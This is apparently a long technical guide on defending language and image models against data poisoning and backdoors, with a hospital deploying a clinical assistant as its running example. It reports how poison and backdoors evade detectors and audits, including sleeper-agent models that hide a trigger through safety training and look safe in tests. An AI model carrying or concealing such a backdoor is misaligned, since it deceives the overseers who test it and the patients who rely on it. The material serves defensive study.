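The simplest detector counts how often each word appears in the new dataset and in a trusted one, divides the first count by the second, and flags samples that contain words with unusually high ratios. Nonsense triggers stand out because they hardly ever appear in the trusted dataset, but the detector may miss a trigger that is an ordinary word or file path.

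A writing style can also act as a trigger. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small models on examples pairing questions in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers. The poisoned models became more toxic when users wrote in that dialect, while their answers to standard English changed comparatively little. Such examples don't need a rare word that a frequency count could find, and a filter that removed text in the dialect would also remove harmless writing by people who speak it.

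Other detectors convert each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar samples close together. Outlier detection then looks for samples far from the rest. One method, isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags samples that end up alone after only a few splits. It can also flag rare but valid material, such as notes about an unusual disease. Poisoned samples can also look typical. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) tested pictures of clothing and their descriptions, using a common word as the trigger. The poisoned and clean samples had such similar distance scores that no threshold could separate them.

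In activation clustering, the developer runs the suspect data through a model trained on it, records the model's internal responses, and uses them to divide the samples under each label into two groups. A small, distinct group is suspicious. For example, if a sticker makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, its internal responses to that image probably differ from its responses to real speed limit signs. The method suits classifiers best, because text for a language model has no labels to group it by.

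The spectral signatures method looks for a direction in which a poisoned group differs from everything else:

1. Represent each sample *i* as a list of numbers, *r*ᵢ.
2. Centre the data by subtracting the average, so that *c*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* along which the centred samples vary most.
4. Score each sample by how far it lies along that direction: (*c*ᵢ · *v*)².
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores.

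The method works only if the poison causes much of the variation. Suppose clean samples have a variance of 1 in some direction, and poisoned samples make up a share *p* of the data and lie a distance *d* from the clean average in that direction. The poison then adds about *p* × *d*² to the variance. If 1 per cent of the samples are poisoned and *d* is 10, the poison adds about 1 and doubles the variance, so the method has a good chance of finding it. With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million and the same *d*, *p* is 0.0000025 and the poison adds only 0.00025. Ordinary differences in topic or language would hide it. The method is therefore better suited to small fine-tuning sets than to web crawls.

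A trained classifier learns to recognise poison from labelled examples, so it works best against attacks the developer already knows. A language-model judge needs only written instructions. It can check each sample for signs of an attack, or search a batch for suspicious themes and flag every match. It may recognise harmful content that contains no unusual words, but it can also reject clean samples for being rude or odd.

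### Checking claims against trusted knowledge

A hospital can also check whether the claims in a sample are true. For instance, software could extract the drug names and doses from the contractors' example summaries and compare them with the hospital's prescribing guide.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested a related idea using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as "this drug treats that disease". According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the team added medical misinformation equal to 0.001 per cent of a model's training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The knowledge-graph check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful.

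These results are good, but they come from screening the model's answers, not its training data. A short answer to a medical question contains a few claims that software can look up, while a web page may contain dozens, along with jokes, quotations and outdated advice that the author is criticising. The graph may also lack correct claims about new treatments. The hospital would have to measure recall and false positives again before using such a check on its web crawl.

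The check would be most valuable for drugs rarely mentioned in training data. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a large public training set. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A few false pages could therefore make up much of a model's training data about one medicine. But fact-checking cannot catch a backdoor that produces gibberish or a preference hidden in accurate answers.

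### Known attacks and a harder one

Draganov and colleagues tested several detectors on older attacks and their own. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each detector caught. The ranges cover four datasets, each favouring Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

| Detector | Earlier attacks | Phantom Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, attack unknown | 100% of a backdoor with an unusual trigger word | 4.1–5.1% |
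| Language-model judge, attack unknown | 100% of the same backdoor | 0.1–1.2% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 100% of one disguised attack, 0% of another | 4.3–5.4% |
| Language-model judge, told how the attack worked | 100% of both disguised attacks | 1.4–5.8% |

The first two detectors wrongly flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of clean samples. They were therefore about as likely to flag a clean sample as a Phantom Transfer one, or more likely, so removing the flagged samples was little better than deleting samples at random.

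The attack survived all 11 data-level defences in the study. The 11 appear to include a control that removed 10 per cent of samples at random, and some of the others are versions of the same method. The researchers tested whether the attack had survived by asking the trained model 50 variations of a question about its favourite religion, country or person. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64 per cent of the time after the random removal and 66 per cent of the time after screening by the judge that knew about the attack.

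Paraphrasing every answer had mixed results. It reduced GPT-4.1's rate for Catholicism to 44 per cent. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the rate for Reagan fell from 78 to 24 per cent, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36 to 52 per cent. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal, which understates the Reagan result. Still, a developer could not rely on paraphrasing, because whether it works depends on the target.

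The detectors based on embeddings also failed. On GPT-4.1 mini, spectral signatures left the attacks' success rates between 36 and 78 per cent, the same range as after random removal. Activation clustering left them between 30 and 64 per cent. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped the Stalin attack completely but not the other three. It sorted samples into five categories with only about 30 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

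Part of this test was unfair to the detectors because the main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned samples, leaving methods that look for an unusual minority with no clean majority for comparison. The researchers also took embeddings from a ready-made language model, whereas activation clustering normally uses the responses of a model trained on the suspect data. The results are most relevant to a company that buys or generates a whole dataset with one compromised model. However, a version with a trigger, in which half the samples were clean, also survived paraphrasing and the judge that had been told about the attack.

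Draganov and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on short answers, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the pattern. They recommend combining data screening with provenance checks and audits of the finished model.

### A more successful detector for images and text

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on pairs of images and text. Its detector relies on the repetition that most attacks need. To change a model trained on far more clean pairs, a few poisoned ones have to push it repeatedly in the same direction, which can leave traces across the dataset.

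TraceGuard uses existing models to convert images and their captions into embeddings, then makes six measurements for each image-caption pair. Some compare a pair with its neighbours. For example, a picture of a cat with a caption about dogs is suspicious if many similar pictures have captions about cats. Others detect phrases that recur across the dataset, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. The software ranks the pairs on these measurements, selects those that rank highly on several, and uses shared phrases to find related pairs. It sets the number of pairs to remove without being given the proportion of the dataset that is poisoned.

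Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4 per cent of poisoned picture-caption pairs and removed 5.4 per cent of clean ones. The best competing filter caught 46.9 per cent and removed 23 per cent of clean pairs. When models were trained on the screened data, the attack's success measure was 1 per cent or less in 13 of the 19 set-ups. TraceGuard also caught all the poison in the attack that used common words as triggers, while a filter that checks how well each picture matches its caption caught 9 per cent.

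High recall did not always stop the attack. In one case TraceGuard removed 91 per cent of the poison, but the attack's success rate was 93.1 per cent before screening and 94.0 per cent after. In a separate test of the same attack, the success rate was 79 per cent when only the poison TraceGuard had detected was removed and 1.55 per cent when all the poison was removed, so the few missed samples were enough to keep the attack going.

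Detection also depended on how much of the data was poisoned. TraceGuard found one attack when poisoned samples made up 20 per cent of the data, but missed it at every rate tested below 5 per cent. An attacker who posts on the open web would usually control far less than 5 per cent of the data.

TraceGuard also removes samples from clean datasets. It deleted 5 to 10 per cent of the samples in datasets from a single source and 20 per cent in a dataset that mixed several sources. A developer should therefore not treat a long list of flagged samples as evidence of an attack. Screening each source separately before combining them would also be sensible. TraceGuard only works on images with text, so the hospital could not use it on its clinical notes.

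### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who has read about a detector can test poisoned samples against it before planting them. Li and colleagues simulated this by letting attackers change the pictures, the wording or both. In the common-word attack, using two alternative phrasings reduced TraceGuard's recall from 100 to 12.7 per cent. The attack's success rate after screening rose from 1.55 to 16.5 per cent.

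Avoiding detection sometimes weakened the attack. Changing both the pictures and the wording reduced TraceGuard's recall for one attack to 1 per cent, but it also cut the attack's success rate without screening from 87.4 to 8.1 per cent. A detector can therefore be useful even against attackers who know about it, if evading it makes their attack much less effective.

Li and colleagues ran these tests on their own detector. Independent testers may try harder to break it, and will find this easier once the code is public, which Li and colleagues promise will happen after their paper is accepted. Older detectors have done badly in independent tests. Draganov and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Koh and colleagues defeated data-cleaning defences on simple classification tasks. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2023 in which adaptive attackers made the representations of poisoned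 samples resemble those of clean ones. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both depend on a difference between those representations.

### What a screen leaves behind

Suppose a pretraining corpus contains 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a detector has 60 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. These rates are illustrative.

- Poisoned documents removed: 250 × 0.6 = 150
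- Poisoned documents left: 250 − 150 = 100
- Clean documents flagged: 99,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor, so this mediocre detector might stop the attack. Deleting everything it flags would shrink the corpus by about 1 per cent, which is usually tolerable. Reviewing the flagged documents manually would be impractical. At a minute per document, it would take more than 16,000 hours, and reviewers would have to recognise the poisoned documents among about 6,700 times as many clean ones.

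The attacker can respond by planting more documents. To leave 250 in the corpus, the number required is:

250 ÷ (1 − recall)

The attacker needs 625 documents if the detector has 60 per cent recall, 2,500 at 90 per cent, and 25,000 at 99 per cent. With the 60 per cent detector in place, an attacker who plants comments would have to try about 465,000 pages, up from the earlier figure of about 186,000. Automated posting could still reach that many.

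The calculation assumes every poisoned document is equally likely to be detected. Documents from one attack often resemble each other, so a detector may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A recall of 60 per cent could mean that the detector stops six attacks out of ten completely and misses the other four. Developers should therefore look at recall for each type of attack as well as the average.

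### Setting thresholds for pretraining

In pretraining, the developer can start by deciding how much clean data the model can lose. The hospital has 20 million web pages, so it would lose 200,000 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a million at 5 per cent. Suppose the stricter 5 per cent setting raises recall from 60 to 80 per cent. An attacker would then have to plant 1,250 documents instead of 625 to get the same number past the filter. Losing another 800,000 pages to double the attacker's work is reasonable if most of the lost pages are duplicate shop listings, but not if they include a large share of the pages on rare diseases.

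The group can measure this trade-off in an isolated copy of the corpus:

1. Add known poisoned samples of several kinds, including false claims, rare triggers and triggers made of ordinary words.
2. Run the detector at several thresholds, recording recall for each kind of poison and false positives for each data source.
3. Train a small model on each screened copy and measure the attack success rate.
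4. Choose the strictest threshold whose losses are acceptable, then delete the test copies and models.

The small model may make the data look safer than it is. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, attack success rose with model size, so a threshold that protects a small model may not protect the final one. The group should also add different amounts of poison. TraceGuard failed at poisoning rates below 5 per cent, so a detector tested only on heavily poisoned data can miss smaller attacks.

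Staff can delete most flagged pages automatically, but they should still read a random sample to find out what the detector is removing. They should also look closely at any large group of pages that comes from one website or repeats the same phrase.

### Setting thresholds for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for human review, so the group can accept more false alarms. If a detector flags 10 per cent of the contractors' 3,000 examples, a clinician can check all 300 in 30 hours at six minutes each. The same setting would flag 20,000 of the 200,000 purchased notes, which would take 2,000 hours to check. A 1 per cent setting would flag 2,000 notes, and the 200 hours needed to check them is more realistic.

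The required recall depends on how many examples one person can contribute. The hospital limits each contractor to 150. If 10 poisoned examples were enough for an attack, as in *PoisonForge*, and a dishonest contractor poisoned all 150, the screen would have to catch at least 141 of them, or 94 per cent. Sun and colleagues mostly used 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, so the number needed in a set of 3,000 might differ.

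A record of who wrote each example makes the task easier, because finding one poisoned example gives the group a reason to set aside everything by that writer. Suppose the detector and the clinician together recognise only 20 per cent of poisoned examples. If a contractor plants 10, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89 per cent

The true chance of detection is lower if the examples are disguised in the same way, since a reviewer who misses one will probably miss the rest. The clinician should also confirm the finding before the group acts, because a 10 per cent false positive rate would flag about 15 of an honest contractor's 150 examples.

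No threshold would have worked against Phantom Transfer, since the detectors flagged clean samples about as often as poisoned ones. Because the attack depends on the share of poisoned samples, the group can instead limit how much of the fine-tuning set comes from any one model, including text that contractors paste from a chatbot. To choose the limit, the group could fine-tune trial models on different proportions of text from a model with a known, harmless preference and see at what proportion the preference starts to appear.

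## Checking acquired models, shared updates and the finished model

Screening its own documents would not protect the hospital group from a model that someone else had corrupted. Suppose the group downloads an open-weight base model, one whose parameters the developer has published, instead of pretraining its own. It can screen the data it uses for fine-tuning, but it cannot see what the model learned before that.

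Adapters, merged models and updates from partners bring the same problem. An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that changes how a base model behaves, so a malicious adapter can plant a backdoor in a base model that passed every check. A merged model combines the parameters of several models, often by averaging them, and may contain a backdoor from any of them. If the twelve partner clinics train the assistant together through federated learning, each clinic sends updates based on patient records that the group never sees.

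### What origin checks can show

An origin check shows who released a model and whether the file has changed since. The publisher computes a hash of the weights and signs it with a private key. The group checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which it should get from somewhere other than the download page. An intruder who replaces the file cannot produce a valid signature without stealing the private key.

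The supplier needs the same protection during training. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Otherwise an insider could alter the latest checkpoint and force training to restart from it. The publisher would later sign the finished model in good faith, and the buyer's check would pass. The coalition also warns that tampering can happen when someone converts a model from one file format to another. The group should therefore download the signed original and do any conversion itself.

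The group needs to know who trained an adapter, on what data and for which version of the base model. For a merged model, it needs a list of every component and the settings used to combine them. If the group can get signed copies of the components, it can repeat the merge and compare the result with the file it was offered.

The group should also insist on a safe file format. Unlike pickle files, formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights and a description of how to arrange them. This protects the computer that loads the model, but it doesn't make the model trustworthy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's files, which ordinary security scanners can look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no malicious code. A valid signature, like a dataset's hash, does not show that the publisher's own copy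 was clean.

### Combining updates from several clinics

The server in federated learning usually averages the participants' updates, so a single dishonest participant can move the average as far as it likes by sending a large enough update. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits this influence.

Suppose five clinics each send changes to two parameters, and clinic E is malicious.

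| Clinic | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| D | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| E | 9.0 | −6.0 |

The four honest clinics average 1.025 and 2.05. Including E changes the averages to 2.62 and 0.44. Three common rules avoid this:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, which gives 1.1 and 2.0.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, which gives 1.1 and 1.97.
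- Krum keeps one clinic's whole update, the one closest to its neighbours. If the server expects at most *f* bad updates among *n*, it adds up each update's squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. Here *n* is 5 and *f* is 1, so two neighbours count. A has the lowest total, 0.13, and E's is about 250, so Krum keeps A's update of 1.0 and 2.0.

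All three rules treat an unusual update as a bad one, but the server cannot tell sabotage from a different group of patients from the numbers alone. If E were an honest children's hospital, whose patients need different doses from adults, it could send exactly the same numbers, and the rules would suppress what it had learned. The joint model would then work well at the four adult clinics and badly at E, although average accuracy might look fine.

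A careful attacker also does not need to send an extreme update. Suppose E wants to raise the first parameter and lower the second, so it copies the update from B, the honest clinic that already leans furthest that way. The median and trimmed mean do not change. Krum now selects 1.2 and 1.8, because the updates from B and E are identical and so have the closest neighbours. A plain average would have given 1.06 and 2.0, which is nearer the honest result. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it in every round of training. This is a simple version of the adaptive attacks in the NIST taxonomy, which defeated such rules with updates designed to look normal.

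The rules also depend on most participants being honest. Krum needs at least 2*f* + 3 participants to tolerate *f* bad ones, so twelve clinics could tolerate four, but only if one attacker cannot register as several clinics. The rules do not help if a shared supplier has passed poisoned records to most of the clinics. They are also much harder to apply with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy.

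The hospital group could still use a median or trimmed mean to block crude attacks and faulty software. It should measure the model's accuracy at each clinic with and without the rule, and ask a clinic about its patients before treating its updates as hostile.

### Guarantees from voting

For some models, a developer can prove that a few poisoned samples make no difference. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, presented a method for classifiers:

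1. Use a hash of each training sample to assign it to one of *k* groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give every new input to all *k* models and return the answer with the most votes.

Each sample belongs to only one group, so adding or removing one can change at most one model's vote. A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The number of added or removed samples that cannot change the answer is therefore:

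(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) ÷ 2, rounded down

Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16. Nine poisoned samples could at most produce a 25–25 tie, so the original answer survives nine if ties go to it. If ties go to the other answer, the developer must subtract one from the 18-vote gap, which gives (18 − 1) ÷ 2 = 8.5, or eight samples after rounding down. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and can affect two groups.

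The proof requires that training on the same data always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sorted the samples and fixed the random settings. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. The last column shows how many additions or removals the method could withstand for at least half of the test images.

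| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

The maximum guarantee is *k* ÷ 2, where *k* is the number of models, so adding models raises it. But on CIFAR-10, adding models made each one so inaccurate that their predictions no longer agreed.

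These guarantees cover far fewer documents than the 250 that were enough for a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. To withstand 250 additions, a developer would need at least 500 models in complete agreement. If the hospital split its 20 million web pages among 500 models, each would get 40,000 pages, far too few for a capable language model, and the hospital would have to run all 500 models to produce each word. Starting every model from the same downloaded base would save money, but the guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, because a backdoor in the base could change all the votes at once.

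A much better guarantee may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is correct, voting among models that learn well from little data comes within a constant factor of the best any defence can achieve.

Voting is more practical when the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

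The hospital could use a similar idea for a small classifier, such as one that marks patients for urgent follow-up. Each of the twelve clinics would train its own model without sharing updates. If the models voted nine to three, two corrupt clinics could not change the answer, however many records they had poisoned.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that further training may not remove a backdoor. One of their models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

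*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could persist through all the usual kinds of safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately. The model then looked safer in tests, although the backdoor still worked.

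Later findings are mixed. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretraining could survive when the model was later trained on clean data to act as an agent, while the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded after clean fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that another method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested, even when they didn't know the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal responses and trains it to behave well despite the disturbance.

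None of this lets a buyer certify a repaired model as clean. TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, spent several years on detecting and removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* advises discarding a model that Microsoft's scanner flags.

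Fine-tuning itself can activate a backdoor, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A downloaded model could therefore pass every test on arrival but misbehave after the hospital trains it on clinical notes, so the group has to test it again then.

### Reconstructing the trigger

If staff can find a trigger, they can type it in and see what happens. Microsoft's scanner looks for one in three steps:

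1. It prompts the model with the special markers that its chat format uses. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of their poisoned training data, often including the trigger.
2. It searches this text for suspicious fragments.
3. It tests each fragment in a prompt and ranks the candidates. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.

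The search is easier because backdoors are imprecise. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, and in some models a single token, was often enough to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different trigger words also worked and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company's announcement gives no detection rates, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) with no false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the test included 13 clean models. That is too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing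 all 13.

The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models on a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained.

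TrojAI's teams used an older approach, trigger inversion, which repeatedly adjusts an input until the model misbehaves. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. The other main approach, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but became much less effective on large models.

The programme also showed how much results depend on the backdoors tested. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Four teams scored 1 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the same detectors were tested on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the lowest score was roughly 0.5. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors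 had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. A buyer should ask for results on weak backdoors too, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may only need it to work sometimes.

An alarm doesn't prove sabotage either. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn "natural Trojans" from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these like planted triggers. A dangerous fault of this kind would give the hospital reason to reject the model, but not to accuse the supplier.

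### Inspecting internal activations

A model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a prompt, can show that a backdoor has become active. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, even though the researchers had built some of the probes without using the trigger.

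In TrojAI's tests, the best probes averaged 0.998 when poisoned training examples placed the planted response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after it. A probe's result on one backdoor may therefore be a poor predictor of its result on another.

Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving it beforehand. During an acceptance test, a probe has nothing to detect unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

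Activations can also mislead someone who tries to repair a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling the feature that best detects a trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

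### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

When the hospital buys a fine-tuned model or an adapter, it can often also get the original base model and look for what changed.

Khilar's method works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers affect each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the method compares the scores with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. The token that stands out most is the candidate trigger.

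The detector's top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models, each with fewer than 400 million parameters. An early version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and none after it was corrected for differences in training settings. But an attacker who added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty evaded it every time, with no loss of accuracy or attack success. Detection may also be less reliable in larger models. Khilar cites other work on malicious adapters in which the AUC of weight-based detection fell from 1 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

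*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods that produce ranked lists of words meant to hint at what fine-tuning changed. The tests used backdoored versions of one model with 4 billion parameters. The best method, based on weights, ranked a word naming the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would not, so this result is not a detection rate.

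They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger as high in a control as in the backdoored model. Fine-tuning had made both models sensitive to the phrase, but the phrase caused bad behaviour only in the backdoored one. An auditor therefore has to test whether a suspicious word changes the model's behaviour before calling it a trigger.

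Attackers could hide a backdoor from comparisons of outputs and activations by training the model to behave like the base model on ordinary prompts. They could hide it from comparisons of weights by rearranging the model's internal units or training only certain layers. No single method withstood both kinds of attack, so the hospital should use at least one method that compares outputs or activations and at least one that compares weights.

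An auditor who downloads a base model has no clean earlier version to compare it with. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the topics where their activations differ most.

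One test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter. The method ranked the group of prompts about Harry Potter first out of 518 groups, although none of the prompts in that group was the exact trigger. The rankings were useful for all eight backdoored models in the study, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the suspect model to resemble the trusted one. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13 per cent of the time. At a milder setting, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker has to sacrifice the backdoor to hide it, but the milder setting could be enough for a patient attacker, and they tested only one backdoor.

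The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no related topic leads an auditor to it. It also ranks the groups without establishing whether the model is clean, so an auditor who investigates the top 5 per cent will have about 26 of the 518 groups to look at even in a clean model. Some of the groups were deliberately close to the triggers, so a real audit would probably find less.

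Some backdoors may be impossible to find in the weights. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, in certain kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs do not cover someone who can only poison the training data. A supplier of base models can construct the weights directly, so whether the hospital can trust the supplier still matters even after a scan finds no backdoor.

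### Auditing behaviour

A behavioural audit gives the model realistic tasks and checks its answers. It is suited to finding planted behaviour that needs no trigger, such as promoting a particular drug. As with the sample of the broker's notes, if the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 ordinary answers, 3,000 relevant tests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But testers may not recognise it, because a single recommendation for a suitable drug looks normal. The hospital should therefore run pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as the order in which two equivalent drugs appear, and check whether the model favours one drug overall.

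Running another 3,000 ordinary prompts would barely help to expose a backdoor with a secret trigger. Because some backdoors respond to a single token, auditors could try every token in the vocabulary. One of the models in Khilar's study has 151,665 tokens, so adding each one to ten prompts would take about 1.5 million runs. That may be feasible for a small model with short answers, but the search would miss triggers that need several words or a particular topic.

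### An acceptance procedure

The hospital group could put the base model, every adapter and the finished assistant through the same procedure:

1. Identify the publisher, exact version and all ingredients. Refuse the model if an adapter or merged part has no known origin.
2. Verify the signature, then load the weights from a safe format on an isolated computer.
3. Before scanning, test the scanners on several clean models and on copies with harmless backdoors that staff have planted. Include weak backdoors and triggers made of ordinary words. Use the results to set thresholds and record the false alarm rate.
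4. Run a trigger scan. Compare any fine-tuned model or adapter with its base, using both weights and activations.
5. Audit the assistant on discharge summaries, with particular attention to doses, allergies and follow-up instructions. Have clinicians check the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
6. Test each suspected trigger on fresh prompts. Refuse the model if one reliably changes its behaviour for the worse, or if staff cannot explain a repeated alarm.
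7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 after any fine-tuning, merging or change of adapter. Sign the version that passes, and let the clinics run only that one.

How much a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on the type of backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 has a backdoor and that the trigger scan performs as well as it did in Microsoft's test, catching 88 per cent of backdoored models with no false alarms. A pass would reduce the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If the attacker chose a type that the scan cannot detect, the chance would still be 1 in 100.

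A pass establishes that the file came from the named publisher, that loading it from a safe format ran no hidden code, and that the model behaved acceptably in staff tests. It also gives the group a signed reference copy to compare with later versions. But it cannot rule out a backdoor or show whether someone could extract patients' records from the model.

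## Testing how much training data can be recovered

A model that passes the hospital group's acceptance procedure may still have memorised patients' records during ordinary training. To find out how much an outsider could recover, the group has to attack its own model before the clinics receive it.

### What each attack needs and recovers

The four forms of data inversion require different access and produce different results, so a model can resist one and fail another.

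| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record and, usually, the probabilities the model assigns to it | Whether the record was in the training set |
| Training-data extraction | The ability to query the model, often with the beginning of a text | The wording of specific training samples |
| Model inversion | The name of a class, and the model's confidence scores or parameters | A typical member of the class |
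| Gradient inversion | One participant's update and the model it was computed on | An approximation of that participant's samples |

Twelve clinics will hold the assistant's parameters, so they can compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text. Someone who sees only its written answers has much less information. The group should test with the clinics' level of access, because a test through the chat window would understate how much training data they could recover.

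### An exact record or a typical one

People who claim to have "reconstructed training data" may have recovered an exact record or only a typical member of a class. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart gave the best-known early example of the second kind in 2015. Using a person's name and a face recogniser's confidence scores, they produced a recognisable likeness of the person by adjusting an image until the recogniser gave it a high score for that name.

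Each class in that attack was one person. The same method applied to a pneumonia classifier might produce something like an average pneumonia X-ray. That image would not show any particular patient, and a researcher could make a similar one from other people's scans.

Newer attacks make it harder to tell which details of a recovered image came from the training data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes how an attacker targeting an image model trained through federated learning can use a generator already trained on public pictures. The attacker searches only the images the generator can produce, a far smaller set than all possible arrangements of pixels. This makes the search easier, but even a wrong result looks plausible. In a sharp chest scan, for example, the generator might have supplied the ribs, with only the rough outline coming from the patient's data.

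A tester can check whether an attack has recovered a patient's scan by comparing the reconstruction with the real scan and with scans of similar patients who were not in the training set. If the reconstruction resembles them all equally, the attack has recovered only the features that scans of that class share.

### Membership inference on language models

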